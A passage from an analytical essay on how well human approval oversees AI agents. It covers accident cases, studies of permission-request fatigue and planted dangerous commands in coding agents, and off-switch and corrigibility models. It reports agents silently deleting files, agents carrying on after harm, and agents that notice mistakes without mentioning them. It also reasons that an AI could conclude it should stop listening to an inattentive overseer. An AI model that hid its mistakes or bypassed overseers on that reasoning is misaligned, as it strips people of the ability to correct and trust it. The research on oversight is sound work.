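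She typed 160, but the order screen was still set to milligrams per kilogram. The software therefore calculated:

160 mg/kg × 38.6 kg = 6,176 mg

That is about 38½ tablets. The doctor dismissed the software's overdose warning. Staff saw such warnings all the time, and most didn't matter. The pharmacist also dismissed a warning and approved the order, which contained the number he had asked for.

A robot then packed the tablets. Before the hospital had a robot, a person would have counted them out and might have wondered why there were so many. The nurse thought the dose was strange, but she knew that a doctor had ordered it and a pharmacist had approved it. When she scanned the packets, the barcode system confirmed that they matched the order, and she gave the patient all of the tablets. He had a seizure several hours later but survived.

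The nurse's several reasons for confidence all depended on the same order. The robot packed what the order specified, and the scanner compared the packets with the order. Neither checked whether the dose was safe for a boy of his size. The doctor and pharmacist could have checked, but the doctor was only making a change the pharmacist had asked for, and the pharmacist was reviewing a change he had requested.

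Of all the people in these accidents, the nurse was in the position most like an AI agent's. She acted last, on an authorised instruction that she had reason to doubt, and she took other people's approval as evidence that it was safe. One phone call to the pharmacist might have prevented the overdose, if he had looked at the dose again.

The comparison with AI is weaker for the machines. The flight computer at Cali could not understand why the crew wanted to go to Rozo, so it could not have asked why they were turning towards Bogotá. The Melbourne laptop could not judge whether the weight was too low for a long-haul flight full of fuel and passengers. Both machines waited for a person's go-ahead but could not investigate further if that person hesitated. These accidents are therefore better evidence of how people come to trust a machine's output than of how an AI would treat people's approval.

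The hospital's software came closest to giving a useful warning. But it issued so many warnings about minor problems that staff learned to click past them all, and they clicked past one about a dose nearly 40 times too high. A language model could explain the problem in words specific to the case, such as "This is 38½ tablets, and he normally takes one," which would be much harder to dismiss out of habit.

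An AI that can object also creates a risk that these machines did not. Nobody would expect a pill-packing robot to judge a prescription, but when an AI agent carries out a plan without comment, its overseer may think it has considered the plan and found nothing wrong. However, the Gemini agents in the customer-service tests sometimes noticed a mistake and didn't mention it.

### How often a second check is independent

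Investigators write accident reports about cases in which every check failed. They rarely have reason to study a flight on which the second pilot caught a wrong beacon and everyone landed safely. Three accidents can show how a check fails, but finding out how often it fails requires watching ordinary work.

The ATSB cites a 2004 study in which Thomas, Petrilli and Dawson observed airline crews. The crews detected fewer than half of their own errors, and they caught only 0.8 per cent of errors through formal defences such as checklists. That figure leaves out errors that checklists may have prevented. The study also found that the crew member who had not made an error could detect it more easily, which is a good argument for having a second person. An earlier study found that people were more likely to notice their own slips, but it used errors that pilots had reported themselves, so it left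 out any that nobody noticed.

A larger test comes from nursing, where many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a child receives them. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Johanna Westbrook and colleagues, 2021) studied this practice at an Australian children's hospital. Observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses to 1,523 patients, and recorded how the nurses carried out each check. A reviewer who didn't know how a dose had been checked then compared the observers' notes with the patient's records to find errors.

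The researchers counted a double check as independent only if the second nurse worked without information from the first that could influence her. In a "primed" check, the first nurse shared such information, for example by telling her colleague the dose she had worked out. The hospital required a double check for 3,563 of the doses:

| Type of check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
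| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or missing | 231 | 6.5% |

The nurses mostly followed the rule, so the hospital would have scored very well on an audit that counted how many doses had a second check, even though only one check in a hundred was independent.

Primed checks also made no clear difference to errors. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower than with an incomplete check or none, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. The study doesn't rule out a modest benefit. It found only 36 independent checks, too few to measure how well they work.

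When the rules didn't require a double-check of a medicine, the odds of an error were 29 per cent lower if nurses did one anyway, a statistically significant difference. Nurses who ask for a second opinion because something worries them may give their colleague a real question to answer, whereas a compulsory check can become a routine. But the researchers did not assign these checks at random. More careful nurses may ask for more of them, or nurses may ask more often when the ward is quiet.

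The pattern resembles what happened with the pairs in Skitka's flight simulator, where a second person who depended on the same aid added little. At Melbourne, one pilot checked the aircraft's settings against a sheet that the other had copied from the same laptop. In all these cases, the two people mostly shared one source of information.

### Giving the last word to the pilot or the machine

Another way to prevent such accidents might be to decide in advance whether the person or the machine should prevail. The two main makers of large airliners have chosen differently, and a study by Kahn and colleagues for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology compares the results.

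Airbus sets hard limits. Pilots can control the aircraft freely within them, but the automated system blocks commands that would damage the structure or lead to a loss of control. Boeing uses soft limits, which pilots can override after a warning. This lets pilots exceed a limit when they have a good reason, but also when they wrongly believe they have one.

Both makers have strong safety records, and Kahn and colleagues don't consider either approach inherently better, but each creates its own weak point. Pilots whose aircraft usually protects them may get too little practice at flying without that protection. On 1 June 2009, ice on an Air France Airbus led to inconsistent speed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched off. The crew then put the aircraft into a stall. They had rarely had to deal with stalls because the automation normally prevented them. The aircraft also gave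 them so many alerts that they struggled to understand what was happening.

Boeing's approach depends on pilots knowing what the machine is doing. For the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down to prevent a stall. Pilots could override it, but Boeing had not explained the change well, and pilots did not respond as the company had assumed. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The crashes are weaker evidence against giving pilots final authority because, according to Kahn and colleagues, Boeing may have broken its own design principles. They do show that a person can formally hold final authority without knowing enough to use it.

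The US Army preferred to run its Patriot missile-defence system in automatic mode, and trained operators to react quickly and trust it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. Two of them killed a total of three people in misidentified coalition aircraft. In some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode, which required an operator to confirm the engagement. The operator had the authority to stop the launch, but confirmed the system's mistake.

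The Navy trained the crews of its AEGIS system to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, under great stress during a fight with Iranian ships, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. Deferring more to AEGIS would probably have prevented this disaster, although the Patriot crews might have prevented their shootings by deferring less to their system. A few incidents can't establish which policy is safer overall, especially as the two services faced different threats.

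A rule about who has the final say also helps only when the person and the machine disagree. At Cali, the flight computer accepted the pilot's choice of beacon, and the pilots didn't realise that this choice had made it turn the plane towards Bogotá. Neither Boeing's soft limits nor Airbus's hard ones would have stopped a gentle turn in the wrong direction. The Airbus at Melbourne had hard limits, but they restricted how the pilots flew it and didn't check the weight the pilots had typed in.

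In San Francisco, the system's warnings conflicted with the staff's order, and the staff dismissed them. A hard limit that blocked any order for 38½ tablets would have protected the patient. But a specialist hospital also treats people who need unusual doses, and a limit that staff can't override could delay the right treatment for them.

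## What happens when people approve AI agents' actions

The hospital staff in San Francisco dismissed an overdose warning because they saw so many that didn't matter. Developers who use coding agents may answer dozens or hundreds of permission requests a day, nearly all for harmless steps. Several studies from 2026 looked at how carefully people answer these requests.

### How a coding agent asks for permission

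A language model produces text, so it can't delete a file by itself. It writes a command, and a surrounding program, called a harness, runs the command and returns the result. The model then chooses its next step. Before running a command, the harness compares it with a set of rules, which may allow it, block it or require a person's approval. If the command needs approval, the harness pauses and shows the user the command.

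Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, reproduce an approval request from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A user had asked Codex to replace a word in a file, and it wrote a script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. One option was to answer "yes" and tell Codex not to ask again about that editing command. The script was harmless, but the user had to read several joined commands to know that. Short commands can be even harder to judge. Zhong and colleagues cite "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

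*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval requests in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, the format that gives the user the least information. Some agents instead ask the user to approve a whole plan, which describes the work in ordinary language and usually arrives before the agent has changed anything. A plan also raises questions the user is likely to have an opinion on, such as which of two methods to use.

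When an agent asks to run a command, it is in the middle of the work, and the command is a small step towards something the user has already asked for. If an agent makes 200 requests in a day, spending half a minute on each would take 100 minutes, mostly on commands that list files or run tests. Someone reading the 140th request also has to remember what the agent was doing and why. A practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that the requests defeat the point of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

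Whereas the engineer in the backup case trusted the agent, people with approval fatigue may approve a request just to get back to work.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports an experiment that measured how often people catch a bad request. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and had them work in a coding environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the text of a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

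The testers refused the command in 143 of the 1,053 sessions, or 13.6 per cent. Anthropic then gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a second AI model) reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89 per cent.

The testers did worse as their sessions went on, while the classifier's catch rate stayed about the same. The testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early, but about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

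Approval fatigue would produce this decline, but it can't be the main reason for the low catch rate, because about five in six testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. They may have trusted the agent, arrived with a habit of clicking "yes", or not cared what happened to the test environment.

The testers also caught few of the commands that the classifier missed. They refused six of the 116 commands that it let through (about 5 per cent), compared with 137 of the 937 that it blocked (about 15 per cent). This suggests that people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands, though six is a small number.

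The biggest weakness of the experiment is that the testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing of their own to lose. A person who thinks a machine holds nothing valuable has little reason to protect it. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of practitioners said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers' catch rate could therefore be well below that of developers working on a live database. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew someone was evaluating them.

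The fall from 17 to 5 per cent may also be partly due to a change in who was still being tested. Testers who read each request slowly would have seen fewer requests in the same time, so those who got past 50 may have been the fastest clickers from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how it decided when to show the dangerous command, though that information would help to rule this out. It also doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was.

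Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, in the announcement that made auto mode the default for many of its customers, and it benefits if customers let its agent work for longer without interruption. But it acknowledges limits to the comparison. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post by its engineers, says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August announcement still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

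The developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that he "absolutely" accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He also pointed out that auto mode would have let 11 per cent of the dangerous commands through, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages.

### Fewer requests in plainer language

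People did much better in a smaller experiment with no company involvement. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. The assistant attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or refused each action individually, and blocked 59.6 per cent of those that went too far.

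That is more than four times the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment, probably because Yan's participants answered only 18 requests, each in plain language, and those who read them kept finding something to refuse. More than a third of the requests overstepped the task, whereas a developer might read a hundred without finding anything wrong.

The two rates don't measure quite the same thing, though, because people may welcome an action they didn't ask for. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which wasn't part of the task, and many of them may have thought it a good idea. It's harder to explain this way why 12 of them let it permanently delete an old work timesheet they hadn't asked it to touch.

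Yan also tested two ways to reduce the number of requests. For a second group, an AI model had already allowed eight routine actions, and people decided on the other ten, which included all seven oversteps. People in a third group set their own rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as deleting something or spending money. For each kind, they chose whether the assistant could always go ahead, had to ask, or could never do it. The table shows the share of people who approved an overstep when the assistant asked them about it.

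| Overstep | Asked about every action | Asked after a model's review | Asked under their own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the airport | 88.2% | 84.1% | 100.0% |
| Permanently delete an old timesheet | 35.3% | 36.4% | 58.6% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35.3% | 40.9% | 65.2% |
| Buy an airport lounge pass | 32.4% | 38.6% | 61.3% |
| Post publicly that the user is travelling | 20.6% | 29.5% | 48.4% |
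| All seven oversteps | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

Filtering out the routine requests didn't make people more careful with the rest. The people who set their own rules were the least careful. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the oversteps that the assistant asked about. People explicitly approved 133 of the 148 oversteps that went ahead in this group. Yan describes a gap between stating a preference and committing to a rule. Choosing "ask" may also have felt like a precaution in itself and made the later answer seem less important.

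The high approval rate partly reflects who received the requests. Someone who had ruled out all deletions never saw the request about the timesheet, so the most cautious people are missing from that row. But this group's overall rate of blocking oversteps was also about 20 percentage points lower, even counting those its rules stopped automatically. Yan recruited some of its members later than the rest, so assignment to the groups wasn't fully random. All three groups felt about equally in control.

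### Why a high approval rate proves little

According to Anthropic, people approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests in real use. The engineers' earlier post gave 93 per cent. Anthropic accepts that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, but says a rate this high suggests many users are "clicking through reflexively".

The approval rate can't establish whether they are. Suppose that five requests in every 1,000 are dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse those five and approve the other 99.5 per cent. Another reviewer might refuse 30 harmless requests because she would rather do things differently, and approve all five dangerous ones. Her 97 per cent approval rate would make her look more careful than the perfect reviewer. Telling the two apart requires knowing which requests were dangerous, so the planted command is better evidence than any amount of ordinary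 usage data.

Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3 per cent of individual permission requests. The same users evidently do push back when they see something to disagree with. But neither rate measures how often users catch mistakes. A user may, for example, reject a sound plan because she prefers another method.

Users' settings reveal more, because people have to choose them. By June 2026, 62 per cent of users had switched to a mode that skips permission requests or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips requests. Many of these users may have been working on machines where little could go wrong.

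Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to let it use their data. A model scored each session on how serious any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm meant damage at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of auto mode sessions.

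These percentages don't measure how often agents cause serious harm, because they leave out ordinary sessions. They also compare people who chose different settings. Users had to turn on auto mode at the time, and those who did may have been more experienced or given the agent different work. In the manual sessions, some harmful actions may have run without an approval request, under a standing rule the user had set earlier. The result fits the experiment with the testers, but on its own it is weak evidence that manual approval caused the difference.

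### How developers describe their own reviewing

In independent surveys, many developers also report approving actions without looking closely. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. Respondents could choose more than one answer. Of the 107, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, a third said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved by default. The true figures may be worse, because people sometimes misremember what they checked, as the pilots studied by Mosier and colleagues did.

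In the same survey, 76.6 per cent of practitioners said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6 per cent did so when a request was unexpected. This is sensible if dangerous requests are easy to recognise. But 31.8 per cent said they focused on the name of the file, and a name such as "old_2024" can mislead.

Many developers who carefully review an agent's code still approve some of its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about how often they approved seven kinds of action this way. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

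This makes some sense, because code can still be read after the agent has finished. But a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code, so even a thorough review later may not reveal it. Only 20 per cent of the developers kept or audited a log of what their agents did.

Knowing about the risks didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The people who rely on agents most probably both hear about more incidents and approve more actions, in ways the survey couldn't fully adjust for. Hearing about incidents is unlikely to make people careless. Developers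 of safety-critical systems also reported more approval without close review than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in each file, were less likely to approve destructive commands, access to passwords or changes to live systems. This may be because diffs give people something specific to check, or because careful people are more likely to read them.

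Neither survey used a random sample of developers, and both recruited partly through social media. Still, the researchers had no product to sell, and their results support Anthropic's claim that many people approve requests without reading them properly.

### When an approval goes wrong

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, from February 2024 to March 2026. In 105 of them, they judged that the way users reviewed actions was a contributing cause. The user had let the agent act without asking in 80 of these, and had approved a request that didn't make its effects clear in 31, with a few reports involving both.

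In one report, a user of the coding tool Cursor turned off the tool's deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user had approved a kind of action for one purpose, but the permission stayed in effect afterward. Alexey Grigorev, by contrast, let one specific command run.

Reports like these can't show how often approval fails, because people post about lost projects but seldom about bad commands they refused. The reports do give some idea of how long mistakes stay hidden. In reports that made the user's awareness clear, 83 per cent of users had noticed the harm immediately and 10 per cent only later. The agents did worse, carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong in 68 per cent of the reports that recorded their reaction.

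An overseer who approves a bad command therefore can't count on the agent to tell her about it afterwards. This doesn't show that approval caused the agents to carry on. Many of them had run without approval, and most studies of permission requests record only what the person does.

### Watching instead of approving

People who stop approving individual actions may still be supervising the agent in another way. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined how people's habits changed with experience across millions of interactions. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and this rose to over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

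Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn is the stretch of work between the moment Claude starts and the moment it stops. Anthropic concludes that as people gain experience, they move from approving each step in advance, which means they rarely need to interrupt, to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

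The rise in interruptions is good evidence that people do not simply stop overseeing their agents, because someone who had stopped paying attention would have no reason to interrupt more. The survey by Wu and colleagues is further evidence, since 57 per cent of the developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.

But interruptions are an imperfect measure of oversight. When Anthropic had Claude sort interruptions by reason, 32 per cent were to provide missing technical context or corrections, 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent came when users had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which need more input however closely they watch. The news site The Decoder observed that even these users let more than 90 per cent of work steps proceed without intervening.

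The comparison is also between users with different amounts of experience, and many users will have stopped using Claude Code before reaching 750 sessions. Those who continued may have been more comfortable with automatic approval from the beginning. Claude Code asked about each action by default at the time, so some of the change could reflect people discovering the setting for automatic approval.

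Claude also stopped without being interrupted. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Its most common reason for stopping, at 35 per cent, was to offer a choice between approaches. Only 11 per cent of stops were to get approval or confirmation. Users may give a choice between approaches more thought than a request to run a command, for the same reasons that they give plans more thought. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not stop at the right moments and may ask unnecessary questions.

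Whether watching an agent can adequately replace approving its actions depends on what the agent can do before someone reacts. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version. If the agent deletes the only copy of a database, stopping it a few seconds later won't bring the data back. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, only 34 per cent of developers said they had intervened because an agent was about to run a risky or destructive command, compared with 65 per cent who said they had intervened because it misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction.

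Such irreversible actions seem rare. In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. Claude judged each action on its own, often without knowing what the customer's wider system did, and Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest-looking actions were tests.

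## How much an approval proves

The testers in Anthropic's experiment stopped 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands they saw, so an approval from one of them carried some information, but not much. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, shows how much. It works with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it isn't:

odds that an approved plan is faulty = odds before review × P(approve if faulty) / P(approve if sound)

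Suppose that 2 per cent of an agent's plans are faulty and that the reviewer approves every sound plan. Both assumptions are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. Before review, the odds that a plan is faulty are 2 to 98, or 0.0204. A reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent of faulty plans approves the other 86.4 per cent, so approval lowers the odds to 0.0204 × 0.864 = 0.0176, a probability of about 1.7 per cent.

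Of every 10,000 plans, 200 would be faulty. The table compares three reviewers, the last of them an imaginary careful one.

| Reviewer | Faulty plans approved, out of 200 | Chance that an approved plan is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 200 | 2.0% |
| Catches 13.6% | 173 | 1.7% |
| Catches 80% | 40 | 0.4% |

When faults are rare, the share of the risk that remains after approval roughly equals the share of faults the reviewer misses. This is true whether the agent gets 2 per cent or 0.2 per cent of its plans wrong.

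Rejecting more plans doesn't by itself make an approval stronger evidence. Suppose the users in Anthropic's data, who reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, rejected sound and faulty ones equally often. Both probabilities in the formula would then be 0.61, and an approval would leave the risk at 2 per cent.

The engineer in the backup case would have approved the deletion whether or not the folder held the backup, so her approval left the risk at 2 per cent. If the agent assumed she caught 80 per cent of faults, it would wrongly estimate the risk at 0.4 per cent.

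A refusal from an inattentive reviewer can be much stronger evidence than her approval. Suppose she refuses 13.6 per cent of faulty plans and 3 per cent of sound ones. Her approval multiplies the odds of a fault by 0.864/0.97, or 0.89. Her refusal multiplies them by 0.136/0.03, or 4.5, which raises the chance of a fault from 2 per cent to about 8.5 per cent. Most of the plans she refuses would still be sound, but if a faulty plan loses 100 times what a sound one gains, the AI should stop. The AI therefore has a statistical reason to obey stop orders while discounting approvals, though whether an AI that does so is corrigible is a separate question.

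### When two parties check

If the AI looks again after the overseer approves, a faulty plan gets through only when both miss it. Suppose each catches 80 per cent of faults and their misses are independent. The share of all plans that are faulty and get through is:

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0008, or 0.08 per cent

That is eight plans in 10,000. Now suppose each makes less effort because the other is there. The overseer catches 13.6 per cent, and the AI catches 20 per cent, which is another assumed figure:

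0.02 × 0.864 × 0.8 = 0.0138, or about 1.4 per cent

This pair lets through 138 faulty plans in 10,000, while one careful reviewer working alone lets through 40, so an organisation that chose the pair because it has more checks would let through more faulty plans.

It is generous to assume that the two checks are independent. A second check helps only when it catches faults that the first one missed. Anthropic's testers stopped only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, so adding a person to the classifier would have cut the misses to 110. Independent checks would have cut them to about 100. Two reviewers who each catch 80 per cent of faulty plans but miss exactly the same ones are no better than one. The two pilots at Melbourne had a similar problem when they compared figures from the same laptop.

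### How poor checking builds trust

An overseer usually learns how reliable an agent is from the mistakes she notices. If 2 per cent of its plans are faulty and she catches 13.6 per cent of them, she notices faults in:

0.02 × 0.136 = 0.0027, or about 0.27 per cent of plans

Unless she learns of the faults she missed in some other way, she will think the agent about seven times more reliable than it is. A reviewer who caught 80 per cent of the faults would estimate the fault rate at 1.6 per cent, close to the true 2 per cent. So the more faults an overseer misses, the less evidence she has that she needs to check more carefully.

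Her estimate of the agent's reliability can rise while the agent stays the same. Suppose her catch rate fell from 17 to 5 per cent, the early and late rates in Anthropic's experiment. She would notice 10 faults in 10,000 plans instead of 34, so the agent would seem more than three times as reliable, and she might then relax further.

A short record of success is weaker evidence still. The engineer's agent had tidied the server a dozen times without trouble. An overseer who catches 13.6 per cent of faults has a 97 per cent chance of noticing none in 12 jobs if the agent gets 2 per cent of its jobs wrong, and an 85 per cent chance if it gets 10 per cent wrong. Someone who noticed every fault would see a clean record 78 per cent of the time with the better agent and 28 per cent with the worse one, so the same dozen jobs would give that person considerably stronger evidence.

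### The off-switch game with an inattentive human

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when an AI has reason to let a human decide. A robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it is unsure how much its plan is worth to her. It can act without consulting her, switch itself off (which is worth zero), or propose the plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

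If the human always chooses correctly, waiting for her decision is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the plan could turn out either good or bad for her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe the robot's reasoning this way: "If H doesn't switch me off, then a must be good for H", where H is the human and a is the plan. An AI in a mutual deference loop behaves as if it had reasoned this way about someone who hadn't examined the plan.

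Suppose a plan gains 1 with probability 0.98 and loses 100 with probability 0.02, and again that the human allows every sound plan. These are the expected values:

- Acting without asking: 0.98 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02
- Waiting for a perfect reviewer: 0.98
- Waiting for a reviewer who catches 13.6 per cent: 0.98 − 0.02 × 0.864 × 100 = −0.75

With the inattentive reviewer, the robot would do better to drop the plan. Waiting breaks even when her catch rate c satisfies 0.98 = 2 × (1 − c), which gives 51 per cent. The rate she needs depends heavily on how bad a faulty plan is:

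| Loss if the plan is faulty | Act without asking | Ask a 13.6% reviewer | Ask an 80% reviewer | Break-even catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.82 | None needed |
| 100 | −1.02 | −0.75 | 0.58 | 51% |
| 1,000 | −19.02 | −16.30 | −3.02 | 95% |

In every row, asking for approval gives better results than acting without asking, so approval is worth keeping even with a poor reviewer, at least if reviewing takes little of her time. But her approval can't justify going ahead with the plans in the lower two rows, and even the careful reviewer's approval can't justify the worst of them.

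The agent in the backup case most needed to look for a second copy, and the game leaves out that kind of search. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information, and warn that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it could and then decide for itself. But an agent can search a drive before deleting a folder without disabling anything.

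They do allow for human error, but of a particular kind. The chance that the human allows a plan worth U to her is:

P(allow) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

The number β measures how error-prone the overseer is. She makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. U is negative for a harmful plan, so the formula gives a chance of approval below one half, however large β is. Anthropic's testers allowed 86.4 per cent of the dangerous commands, which no value of β can reproduce. The formula describes a person who has some idea of what the plan is worth and sometimes makes mistakes, so it doesn't fit someone who clicks "yes" without reading.

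A more general result in the same paper does cover her. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to wait, compared with its best alternative, is:

σ² × (average slope of P(allow)) − |μ| × P(correction)

The slope measures how much more likely the human is to allow a plan as the plan gets better. A correction is any case in which she overrules the robot's best guess. If she allows everything, the slope is zero and the robot's incentive to consult her can't be positive, even when it is unsure and would otherwise have a reason to ask.

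In the game, the robot seeks the human's approval and leaves its off switch alone for the same reason, which is that her choices are good evidence of what is best for her. If the robot is certain of the plan's value and thinks she may choose badly, it does better to bypass her. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly proves that with a fallible human, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain. An AI that learned how seldom its overseer catches mistakes might therefore conclude that it should check more, or stop listening to her.

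The human may also lack the facts. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) drop the assumption that she knows everything the AI knows. They find that more communication never lowers the value the human and the AI can achieve together, but that adding a limited channel can make the AI defer less when both play as well as possible. An approval request that gives only a folder's name, size and date is a very limited channel.

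### Obedient robots and vigilant humans

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should simply obey a human who knows what she values but sometimes gives orders that don't serve it. The robot treats each order as evidence about her preferences, then does what it estimates she would most prefer. The paper proves that the best possible robot follows every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise, it serves her better by sometimes disobeying. The more mistakes she makes, the larger this advantage eventually becomes, although her mistakes also make her preferences harder to learn from her orders.

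That advantage depends on the robot having a good model of what she might care about. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the relevant features disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues conclude that in the long run designers should aim for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now they should make robots err on the side of obedience.

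Their advice concerns what the human wants. In the model, she and the robot see the same state of the world, so her orders never rest on a false belief about it. The model therefore doesn't cover an order like "Delete old_2024, we have another copy" when no other copy exists.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, state what the human must do for the AI's obedience to protect her. They define shutdown instructability, a version of corrigibility with three conditions. The AI must shut down whenever she asks. Shutting it down must not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline, so that it can't make itself indispensable. The AI must also ensure that she is "vigilant", meaning that she asks for a shutdown whenever stopping the AI would be better on average than letting it continue, given the information she has. They prove that an AI meeting all three conditions does her no harm on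 average.

The guarantee holds only if the human is vigilant with probability one. Carey and Everitt explain that if she lapses even once, she could suffer because she failed to control the AI. The testers fell far short of this standard, since most of them approved the dangerous command when it was on the screen in front of them.

In another way, vigilance demands less than it seems to, because the definition doesn't require an overseer to find out more than she already knows. If an engineer knows only that 2 per cent of plans are faulty and that a faulty one loses 40, approving a plan has an expected value of 0.18. She can approve every such plan unread and still be vigilant. If a faulty plan loses 100, the expected value is −1.02, and she is vigilant only if she refuses or learns something that makes it positive. A vigilant overseer can therefore approve a plan that destroys her records,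 provided approving it was a good bet given what she knew.

Carey and Everitt admit that shutdown instructability requires constant supervision, which may be impractical. They also point out that the human's vigilance depends on her true values, so an AI would have to know those values to guarantee vigilance. An AI that knew them would need her instructions much less.

### Deciding whether to check

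The catch rate depends partly on whether people and agents choose to check. Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of plans are faulty, a faulty plan causes a loss of 1,000, and a check takes time and effort worth 5 and catches 80 per cent of faults. Suppose also that both parties care about the whole loss, and that the plan is worth running unless a check finds something wrong.

If nobody else checks, a check prevents an expected loss of:

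0.02 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 16

That is well worth 5. If the other party already catches 80 per cent, only a fifth of the faults are left to find:

0.02 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 3.2

Now the check costs more than it saves. The table gives the overseer's total expected cost, which is the cost of her own checking plus the loss from faults that get through. The AI's costs are the same with the roles reversed.

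| | AI checks | AI doesn't check |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer checks | 5.8 | 9 |
| Overseer doesn't check | 4 | 20 |

If the overseer and the AI can each predict what the other will do, one checks and the other doesn't. The one who checks would raise their own loss from 9 to 20 by stopping, and the other would raise theirs from 4 to 5.8 by checking too. If neither checks, either could cut their own loss from 20 to 9 by starting. Both will keep skipping the check only if each wrongly believes that the other is doing it.

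Moderate trust in the AI is enough to make the overseer skip her own check. If she thinks the AI catches a share r of faults, her check is worth 16 × (1 − r), which drops below the 5 she saves by not checking once r passes about 69 per cent. She can expect the AI to miss three faults in ten and still sensibly leave the checking to it. If the AI hasn't checked at all, she has given up a benefit of 16 to save 5. Her approval then keeps the AI's own mistake going, because it looks the same whether or not she checked.

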